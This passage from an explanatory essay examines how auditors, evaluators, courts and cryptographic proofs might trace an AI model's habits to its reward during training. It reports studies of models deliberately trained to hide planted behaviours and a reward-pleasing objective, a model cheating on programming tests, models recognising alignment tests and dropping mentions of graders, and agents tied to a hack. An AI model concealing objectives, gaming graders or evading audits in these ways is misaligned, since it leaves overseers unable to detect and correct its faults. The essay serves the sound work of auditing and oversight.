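| Reports from Petri, an automated tester that holds long conversations | 30.9% | Yes |
| Prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion, with inputs by the investigator | 34.5–35.0% | No |
| Prefilling, with inputs by a helper model | 51.6% | No |
| User-turn sampling, with inputs by a helper model | 53.2% | No |
| Text completion, with inputs by a helper model | 58.0% | No |
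| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% | No |

Text completion gives the model raw text, without the markers that divide a chat into turns, and lets it continue. User-turn sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of an answer. Both take the model out of the assistant's role, in which it had learned not to reveal the planted behaviour. For example, some models invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which helped the investigator discover the planted favouritism towards Anthropic's staff.

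These methods helped only when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the investigator had to write its own inputs, it did not use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

The three best tools all require control over the raw text the model receives. A chat API adds the turn markers itself, and the leading companies have withdrawn prefilling. An outsider testing GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 can therefore use only the methods in the first two rows. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might find more with these methods, but nobody can measure that on a commercial model whose faults are unknown.

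The percentages also depend heavily on which behaviours the researchers chose. With chat alone, the investigator identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The 896 runs cover only 14 behaviours, so they are much weaker evidence about other behaviours than the number of runs suggests. If success rates had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across behaviours, the average would have a standard error of about 8 points as an estimate for behaviours in general.

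### Why looking inside the model did not help more

Five of the tools used the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks that activity down into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable subject. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words. Such tools might reveal what conversation does not, because a model trained to keep a secret could still represent it internally.

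Internal tools sometimes helped the investigator find planted behaviours. In models that had learned from documents and imitation, it found a planted scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs using text completion with a helper. Averaged over all the target models, no internal tool did as well as the best prompting tools.

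Sheshadri and colleagues attribute much of this to how the investigator used its evidence. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. The investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Some tools were misleading. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

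How the researchers had planted the behaviour affected auditors' success more than most of the tools did. On models that had learned from documents, text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs after imitation training and 82.6 per cent after KTO. Together with the overall success rate of 58.0 per cent, these figures imply an average of about 31 per cent on models that had learned from demonstrations. This makes sense, because only the models trained on documents had seen written descriptions of their behaviour, which they could reproduce when continuing raw text.

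Auditors had the least success with models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO. Their success rate on these models averaged 22.2 per cent across tools, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Real training seldom includes documents that describe the model as having a fault, so in this respect a reward misfire is probably closer to the hard cases than the easy ones.

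AuditBench may also be too easy throughout, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's internal activity that is fairly easy to interpret. A habit that emerged over a long period of reinforcement learning may be more diffuse.

Auditors who can fine-tune a model have another method. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of the adjustable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour tends to need fewer adjustable weights to show it openly. When 5 per cent of the weights could change, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 64 per cent of the full-training level for claiming to have run code that it hadn't, but 0 per cent for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. An earlier large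 search for prompts had also found the false claims about running code, but neither of the other two behaviours.

The method also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from the model they came from, though the researchers had chosen models that clearly showed their planted behaviour. The auditor must suspect the behaviour in advance, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other methods in a realistic audit. Customers cannot fine-tune GPT-6 Astra.

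### Naming the behaviour is not finding the cause

An AuditBench run counts as a success if the investigator names the behaviour, even without explaining how training produced it. For the flattering model, "It flatters its users" would be a correct answer. The researchers planted every behaviour by fine-tuning, so there was no reward misfire for the investigator to find.

The scoring is also lenient if the goal is a diagnosis, because a list of guesses can count as a success when most of them are wrong. If each successful list contained only one correct guess, about 1 guess in 28 was right with chat alone, and 1 in 17 with the best tool. All 56 models had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew there was one to find, so the success rates do not measure how often it would report one in a model that had none.

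AuditBench's most informative case for finding causes was a behaviour nobody had planted. Some of the first models finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for unplanned behaviour and found it in 2,240, all but five of which came from models that had gone through KTO. They then checked the KTO data and found that an average of 11.2 per cent of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. After they corrected the data and retrained, the rate in the worst model fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent, and the few remaining detections were false alarms.

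The transcripts were enough to find the behaviour. Comparing models with known training histories pointed to the stage responsible. But the researchers needed the training data to identify the fault and a new training run to confirm it. (The success rates given above come from the corrected models.)

### A model trained to please reward models

One planted behaviour comes much closer to the subject of rewards. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and to hide this. Three of four human teams detected the objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and published the result. ("Model organism" is the field's term for a model that researchers have given a fault in order to study it.)

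The researchers first fine-tuned Llama on documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as favouring chocolate in recipes and unnecessary decimal places. They then sampled answers, scored each by how many relevant biases it followed, and used DPO to train the model towards the high-scoring ones. They left five biases out of this stage, but the model began to follow those more often too. This is good evidence that it had learned to produce whatever reward models favour, not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal this objective.

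Simple black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, then failed. An automated questioner got almost no confessions, even when it could prefill the model's answers or was given the secret. In the original Claude version, user-turn sampling exposed something about reward model biases in 1.2 per cent of samples, and asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4 per cent. Both rates were nearly zero in the replication.

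A sparse autoencoder gave a more promising result. One of its features, number 30277, was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, added needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. These habits have nothing obvious in common except that the documents had listed them as behaviours that reward models score highly, and the feature was active on those documents too.

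The replication's summary describes this feature as related to reinforcement learning, which overstates the connection. In the original Llama, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, as well as to text about machine learning. The researchers already knew the model's secret objective when they found the feature, and an auditor who didn't might have taken it for a chemistry feature. The researchers did not run an auditing game on the model, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

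The replication still differs from a reward misfire because the researchers wanted the score to favour these habits and had given the model documents explaining what reward models prefer. A developer who rewards a habit by accident would not supply documents describing that preference.

### When auditors have to find the root cause

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test, using a version of the Claude model that pleases reward models. To succeed, the auditor had to establish that the model was exploiting known biases in reward models, not just notice a symptom such as adding chocolate to recipes.

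Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a snapshot of a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model is trained to describe the snapshot, and a second is trained to reconstruct it from the description. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. The paper reports that auditors with the tool found the root cause of the planted behaviour in 12 to 15 per cent of runs without seeing any training data. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other tools for inspecting the model's internals.

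The tool invents details, so its users look for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims. It also requires access to the model's weights. The "root cause" in this game is an objective inside the model, so auditors who find it would still have to trace it to the training that put it there.

Access to training data made the game much easier, but auditors who could search only the pretraining documents did better than those who could also search the data from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Auditors with the extra data tended to assume that the fault came from post-training and looked mainly there, while those with only the pretraining documents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented research almost immediately. People who already suspect a reward could also focus too much on post-training data and overlook evidence in the pretraining documents.

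Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers suspected that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. Finding this cause required access to both the model's weights and its fine-tuning data.

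### Asking the model itself

An easier approach is to ask the model why it behaves as it does. This may work because models can sometimes describe tendencies that nobody has described to them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure. However, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* that this ability is easy to induce but specific to particular tasks.

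A model may also deny behaviour that it could report. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to train GPT-4.1 not to do this, using 770 short examples. In each example the model answers a factual question, falsely in half the cases, and then says truthfully whether its answer was right. The researchers tested the trained model on long tasks in which the system prompt gave it an aim, such as booking flights only on one expensive airline, and told it to keep that aim confidential.

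Before the training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to a secret aim. Afterwards it nearly always did, and its false admission rate was 0 to 1 per cent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of admissions that are true with the share of secret aims it admits, rose from 0 to 0.98. It also revealed 28 to 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

But the secret was in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it. Li and colleagues warn that aims acquired through training may behave differently. They also ran an experiment with hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to label its answers true or false according to the facts mostly removed the benefit, while training it to report its own mistaken beliefs restored much of it. At best, then, the method makes a model report what it believes about itself, which may be wrong.

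Results were weaker when the secret came from training. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried to make five kinds of dishonest model more truthful. Their best combination of fine-tuning and prompting raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 65 per cent. They made the least progress on the Claude model that pleases reward models, whose honesty rate was 36 per cent with honesty fine-tuning and 10 per cent with prompting. They also doubt how well that model knows its own goals, so a low score may partly reflect ignorance.

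*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess to misbehaviour. They rewarded the model for its ordinary answers and, separately, for complete and accurate reports of how those answers had broken the rules. In 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved.

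In the test for invented facts, the model invented something and admitted it in 39.2 per cent of cases, and invented something without admitting it in 2.9 per cent, so it admitted about 93 per cent of its inventions. But in another 11 per cent of cases it confessed to an invention it hadn't made, which means more than a fifth of its confessions were false. The researchers also acknowledge that a model will not confess to behaviour it doesn't know is wrong, which would include many habits that a misfiring reward had taught it to treat as good answers.

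In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on, called an introspection adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behaviours. On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, against 53 per cent for the next-best tool they compared. AuditBench's current figure for its best tool is 58.0 per cent, which reduces that lead to about one point. When applied to the replicated reward-pleasing model, the adapter named 16 of the 52 biases, whereas the model named two without it. In 100 answers, the adapter never mentioned the objective behind the biases, which was to score well with reward models. It also often reports behaviours that the model does not have.

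| Method | Access it needs | What it has revealed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct questions | Chat | Some learned tendencies, unreliably |
| Honesty prompts | API | Little about the objective of the reward-pleasing model |
| Self-report fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Secret aims stated in the prompt |
| Introspection adapter | Weights, plus many specially trained copies | Planted behaviours, but not the objective behind them |
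| Confession training | The developer's own reinforcement learning | Rule-breaking in the latest answer |

None of these methods gives a model a record of its own training. The training software doesn't normally show the model its rewards in a form it could later recall. A model's explanation of why it was trained to do something may come from text it was trained on about how companies train models in general.

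In the reward-pleasing replication, for example, a questioner asked the model, before it was trained in concealment, why it stated probabilities as odds as well as percentages. The model attributed the habit to biases in reward models and cited a University of Oxford study from December 2024. The answer was confident, specific and roughly right about how training had favoured the habit. But the Oxford study was fictional, and the model's only source for it was the researchers' synthetic documents. If those documents had attributed the habit to contaminated fine-tuning data, the model might well have given that explanation instead.

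The same could happen with a commercial model whose training text includes OpenAI's article about goblins. If asked about its fondness for goblins, the model might attribute it to a reward for a nerdy personality, whether or not any reward had affected it. Because the model would be likely to answer this way in either case, the answer is very weak evidence that a reward was the cause. Self-reports are more useful as leads to test. If a model says that it adds chocolate to recipes, an outsider can ask it for a hundred recipes and count how many include it.

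### Reasoning that mentions graders

A model's reasoning text has an advantage as a source because the model writes it while working and not in reply to an auditor, but its value may be limited if the model reasons about how a task might be graded or monitored. In March 2026, OpenAI described a growing tendency in its models to do this. During a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning before any safety training, the share of reasoning on alignment tests in which the model recognised that it was taking such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. More general mentions of graders and oversight also rose in capability tests. In one task they rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain that increase.

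Because OpenAI compared checkpoints from a single training run, this is good evidence that reinforcement learning increased such reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about what the rewards favoured, because the model's guesses about the grader could be wrong. The model speculated about hidden tests, "watchers" and a "scoreboard", and used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably. OpenAI also says that when the model misbehaved, its reasoning text did not directly show why.

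A model's written reasoning may also leave out the grader. On a task about falsifying logs, the share of reasoning that mentioned graders or oversight fell from 54.9 per cent late in this training to 2.7 per cent in the released model. OpenAI does not yet know whether o3 stopped considering the grader or only stopped writing about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a model can consider a reward without writing about it. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though its internal activity represented the reward. When they altered that activity to replace "reward" with "penalty", the model gave odd numbers more often.

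Outsiders usually cannot read a model's raw reasoning because the companies hide it from customers. Even if they could, they would rarely find mentions of graders in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed such mentions in about 0.03 per cent of the ChatGPT turns it sampled, and each one would show only the model's prediction of what a grader would reward.

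## Developer records, outside inspectors and the law

A developer can often look up what an outside auditor has to infer, provided it kept the right files. These records bear most directly on whether a reward misfired:

| Record | What it would show | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward code and the weight of each signal | Whether the reward scores an answer with the habit above the same answer without it | Whether such answers came up in training |
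| Rollouts with their scores | Whether answers with the habit won, by how much, and on which signal | Whether the model learned the habit from those wins |
| Origin of the fine-tuning data | Which examples contain the habit, and which person or model wrote them | Where that person or model got it |
| Saved checkpoints | When in training the habit grew | Which of the changes made at that time caused it |
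| Results of retraining without the suspected cause | Whether the habit depends on that cause | Whether the designers wanted the habit |
| Design documents and instructions to raters | What the designers wanted | Whether training produced it |

An inspector with the reward code could remove the goblin from an answer and rescore it, a test OpenAI did not report running. Retraining results may not exist until someone pays for the run.

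An inspector can also check the records against each other. Suppose the checkpoints show a metaphor in 2 answers per 1,000 before reinforcement learning and in 30 per 1,000 afterwards. With a drift penalty β of 0.04, the formula for an ideally trained model gives a reward advantage of about 0.11 for answers with the metaphor. If the scored rollouts show an advantage of only 0.01, that advantage is too small to explain the growth under the formula. The company's algorithm may inflate small reward gaps, as GRPO does, or the habit may have spread from another kind of prompt.

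### What a company's own account is worth

Companies sometimes publish what they found in their records, as OpenAI did for the goblins and the flattery and Anthropic did for the Claude Code decline. These accounts are firsthand evidence, but they come from companies with an interest in what readers conclude.

There are decent reasons to believe developers who report faults in their own rewards. A company seldom gains by inventing such a fault, and many employees would know if it did. OpenAI's goblin account also includes details that a made-up story wouldn't need, such as the finding that the frogs were legitimate. LM Arena's figures supported the part that outsiders could measure.

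Selective disclosure is a bigger problem than lying. The company decides which faults to write up, which figures to include and when to stop looking for causes. A fondness for goblins is also about the least embarrassing result a misfiring reward could produce. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from a company's silence. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a misfire caused a model's habit, and the company publishes one misfire in ten, its silence lowers that chance only to about 28 per cent.

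After the April update made its model flatter users, OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations. Outsiders can't fully check whether it has done so, because they don't have a list of the changes it made.

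METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought showed little about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

METR reached that view using material that ordinary readers did not have. Anthropic gave it an internal review of the report, some monitoring results and the survey questions. METR had also already seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. Neither of OpenAI's accounts came with a review of this kind.

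System cards, the documents that companies publish about new models, are less useful here because they mostly describe tests of the finished model. OpenAI writes them for big launches, so an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter people might not get one. Companies can also publish such documents late or not at all. Stanford HAI, a research institute, notes that Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 very late and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

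Published behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, help with the last row of the table. They record what the company wants before anything goes wrong, which makes it harder for the company to claim later that a fault was intended. They do not show how the company turned those aims into reward scores.

### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

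The drop exaggerates how much less companies now disclose, because Wan and colleagues also rewrote many of the indicators and scored several companies for the first time. But some of it is real, since some companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed in earlier years. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

The total is a poor guide to reward design in any case. Only 34 of the indicators concern how a company built its model, so a company could score 66 while disclosing nothing about that. Some of the 34 would help an investigator a little. To satisfy one of them, a company must name the five main sources for each way it acquired data, including having models write it. A good answer might reveal that an earlier model had written the fine-tuning examples.

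*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a blog summary by aicatnews, reports that companies now have to list the capabilities they specifically optimised in post-training, whereas a vague description of what the model could do used to be enough. But a company could honestly list "coding" and "following instructions", and neither entry would help anyone find a reward that favoured goblins.

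Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics. They note that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all landed in the middle of the ranking, and suggest that large companies want to avoid coming last but have little reason to come first.

### The argument for deeper access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), an early case for deeper access, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers will miss problems and have trouble explaining the ones they find. They wanted auditors to have access to the weights and to what they called "outside-the-box" information, which includes training methods, code, data and internal test results. For reward misfires, the outside-the-box information matters more, because even a complete set of final weights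 does not contain the reward or the reference model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and 47 co-authors, 2026) proposes a profession based on this idea. It defines a frontier AI audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including models that only employees use. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI generally. According to Fortune (2026), that level involves limited access and resembles the outside testing that labs already allow, so adopting it would not necessarily give outsiders any more access to a reward model.

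Developers mainly object that reward design is a trade secret. This is a fair reason not to publish it, since the choice of signals and weights is expensive to work out and fairly easy to copy, but a weaker reason to withhold it from an inspector who has signed a confidentiality agreement. An outsider may also need only a small part of the information. OpenAI named the reward behind the goblins without publishing its formula, and a competitor could do very little with the name.

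Outside access also creates a security risk, because weights or methods can leak in more ways when more people have access to them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) warns that malicious actors could use some of the information that bears on safety. Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors run tests through a controlled interface or on the company's premises, so that they never take away a copy of the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes a general scheme for providing access securely.

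Publishing a reward model or an auditor's exact checks could make gaming easier. Anybody could use a published reward model to find text it overrates and, for example, fill the web with it. A developer who knew the checks in advance could train a model to pass them. These are reasons to keep particular files and tests secret, but not to prevent an auditor from choosing fresh answers and scoring them on the company's own machines.

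### What evaluators were allowed to see in 2026

In 2025, Anthropic let METR read an unredacted draft of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and answered METR's follow-up questions with further non-public evidence. Access widened considerably the next year.

Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR was studying whether AI agents could start running inside the companies without permission, so it had no particular reason to ask for scored rollouts.

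METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about its terms with the companies. Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected these choices. Some caution of this kind is good editing, but readers can't tell how much of it served to protect those relations.

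OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research investigate an incident in which its agents had set off a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the investigation was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. The investigators noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. An auditor of reward records would face the same problem, and a missing reward signal is harder to notice than a missing transcript.

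The most extensive access so far began in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators start with narrower investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

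Reuters does not list reward design among the exclusions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic considers access to training and safeguards necessary for a proper evaluation. METR's staff may well be able to read reward code, then, but they may not be able to publish what they find, because Anthropic classes training information as commercially sensitive.

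METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is better than redacting silently. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers of such a report have to trust METR instead of the company, and they still can't weigh those interpretations themselves.

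On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making this sort of arrangement compulsory. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists independent evaluators with "employee-like access" among the measures, along with mandatory risk assessments and safety tests. Such an evaluator could open the reward code and rescore a few hundred rollouts in a day or two. But the proposal is about models that become too dangerous or improve too quickly, so it is less clear that anyone would ask evaluators to do this. A law could require evaluators and still leave ordinary misfires such as flattery outside their task.

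### What legislation requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring information about reward design. Under Annex XI, developers of general-purpose models must document details including their training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". They must also document the type and origin of the training data and how they selected it.

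A developer could answer the question about optimisation truthfully and reveal very little. "Correct, helpful and safe answers" might be enough for a general description, and it would fit OpenAI's training both before and after the goblins. The Act doesn't explicitly require developers to disclose separate reward signals, their weights or any scored rollouts. The answer would still record what the designers wanted.

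Under the EU AI Act, the developer must give the model's documentation on request to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, or to national authorities. The Act binds them to confidentiality, so the public can't read the documentation, but the developer must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The duty to keep the documentation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

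The Commission can also demand further information and, if that is not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act allows it to request access to source code for an evaluation. This could plausibly include reward code, which makes the evaluation power the strongest existing legal route to the records in the table. But an evaluation must serve a purpose set out in the Act, such as checking compliance or investigating a systemic risk. Flattery that damaged many users' mental health might justify one, but goblins almost certainly would not. Fortune reports that some people read the Act and its code of practice as implying a need for independent auditors.

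California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophes, defined as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks, report on new models and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The act does not require them to disclose reward signals. Under the nearest provision, if a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, the developer must report the incident but need not disclose the reward that encouraged it.

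The California law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, so an employee who found a reward that dangerous could tell the authorities. An employee who leaked the cause of a model's irritating verbal tic could not count on that protection. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to follow broadly the same approach, and it also doesn't require developers to disclose reward design.

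The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress that has not become law, would go further on auditing. amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter, describes two levels of duty. Large developers would need annual independent audits of whether they follow their own published safety plans. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire licensed organisations to judge whether those plans are good enough. These organisations might need to look at rewards, but only where the rewards bear on catastrophic risk. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the government could restrict a company's development work if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

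Congress can request documents without a new law. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records promises of investigations and subpoenas, with AI companies among the subjects. A committee could subpoena OpenAI's records on the thumbs-up signal, but its members might not know to ask for each signal's scores separately.

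### What a lawsuit could reach

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints include claims that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

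In a lawsuit, each side can demand records from the other during discovery. American courts generally allow these demands if the material is relevant to the claims and proportionate to the case. If the states argue that OpenAI knew its training encouraged the model to agree with vulnerable users, the thumbs-up signal, its weight and the internal messages about it all become relevant. The messages could be especially valuable because they would show what the designers intended and what they had noticed before the launch.

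Trade secrecy doesn't usually prevent discovery, because a judge can limit who sees the material and where. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for authors suing it over copyright inspect its training data on a secured computer with no internet connection. The same arrangement would work for reward code. Court rules commonly allow the other side to test the material as well as read it, so an expert could in principle run the code on pairs of edited answers.

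Once a company reasonably expects to be sued, it generally has to keep relevant records. These can include scored rollouts, which take up a lot of storage and which the company might otherwise delete before anyone asked for them.

But the states can win without showing what in training caused the chatbot's behavior. A chatbot that encourages delusions does the same harm whether it learned to do so from a reward signal or from fine-tuning examples, and the claim that OpenAI misled people about safety concerns what the company knew and told them. The states' lawyers may therefore never request the rollouts. They would also have trouble making OpenAI retrain a model without the suspect signal, since discovery mainly covers records that already exist. If the case settles, the public may see none of what the lawyers obtained.

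Amodei's proposal for new safety laws would leave this route open. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that companies would remain liable for harm under existing law even if they met all the new requirements.

### Proofs of training

A regulator or court that receives a company's reward code still has to trust that the company trained the model with that code. Cryptography can reduce that need for trust.

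The basic tool is a commitment, a short digital fingerprint of a file that the company publishes before anyone asks to see the file. Changing the file afterwards would change the fingerprint, so the company can't secretly substitute a better-looking version later. To make a whole training run checkable, the company would commit to the starting weights, the data in the order it was used, the training code including the reward, the random numbers and the final weights.

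One way to check the run is to repeat parts of it. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues had the trainer save checkpoints at regular intervals. A verifier reruns the training for some of these intervals and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. The verifier has to accept small differences because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

The computation needed depends on how much the verifier wants to rule out. Suppose a company used an undeclared reward in 5 per cent of 1,000 intervals. Rerunning 10 random intervals takes 1 per cent of the original computation and has about a 60 per cent chance of missing all the undeclared ones. Rerunning 60 takes 6 per cent and reduces that chance to about 5 per cent. The tolerance for rounding is a more basic weakness, since it leaves room for forgery. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang and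 colleagues, 2023) showed ways to exploit such weaknesses.

The verifier also has to see the data and code, which companies don't want to reveal. A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier confirm that a computation on the committed files was correct without seeing them. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) presents one for training. Checking a proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step on an image network with 10 million parameters. Large language models can have tens of thousands of times as many.

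Proving that a given model wrote a given answer has become much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a research prototype in which the provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights and then attaches a proof to each reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor for a version of the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. A proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and anyone can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads.

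Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, which makes FlashProve more than 5,000 times as fast. FlashProve still uses 70 to 95 times as much processor time as running the model.

If companies adopted something like FlashProve, an outsider could find out whether an API had changed its model by checking whether the commitment had changed, instead of running statistical tests. The commitment wouldn't cover the rest of the product layer, and it would reveal nothing about how the company had trained the weights.

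FlashProve could eventually become one part of a proof of reinforcement learning, but it would require a lot of computing time and storage. At the reported speed, proving a million rollouts of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about 108 days and produce 19 terabytes of proofs. FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes to commit to a model, and reinforcement learning keeps changing the weights. Commitments alone would take 27 days for a run with 1,000 updates, unless someone found a shortcut. FlashProve also covers only deterministic answers of limited length, whereas rollouts normally involve random sampling. These estimates exclude the work of proving the scores and the updates themselves.

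Even a complete proof that took little compute would establish only that the declared code, run on the declared data, turned the starting weights into the final ones. This would still be useful, because it would rule out an undeclared reward in that run and confirm that an inspector who rescored answers was using the reward that had shaped the model.

A proof that the training followed the code would not show that the reward did what its designers wanted. OpenAI could have produced a valid proof for GPT-5.4, and it would have shown that the Nerdy reward, which favoured goblins, was applied correctly at every step. Anthropic's faulty reward code would also have passed, because the training ran it as written, including the part that read the chain of thought. Someone would still have had to read the code, score some answers and notice that the results were wrong.
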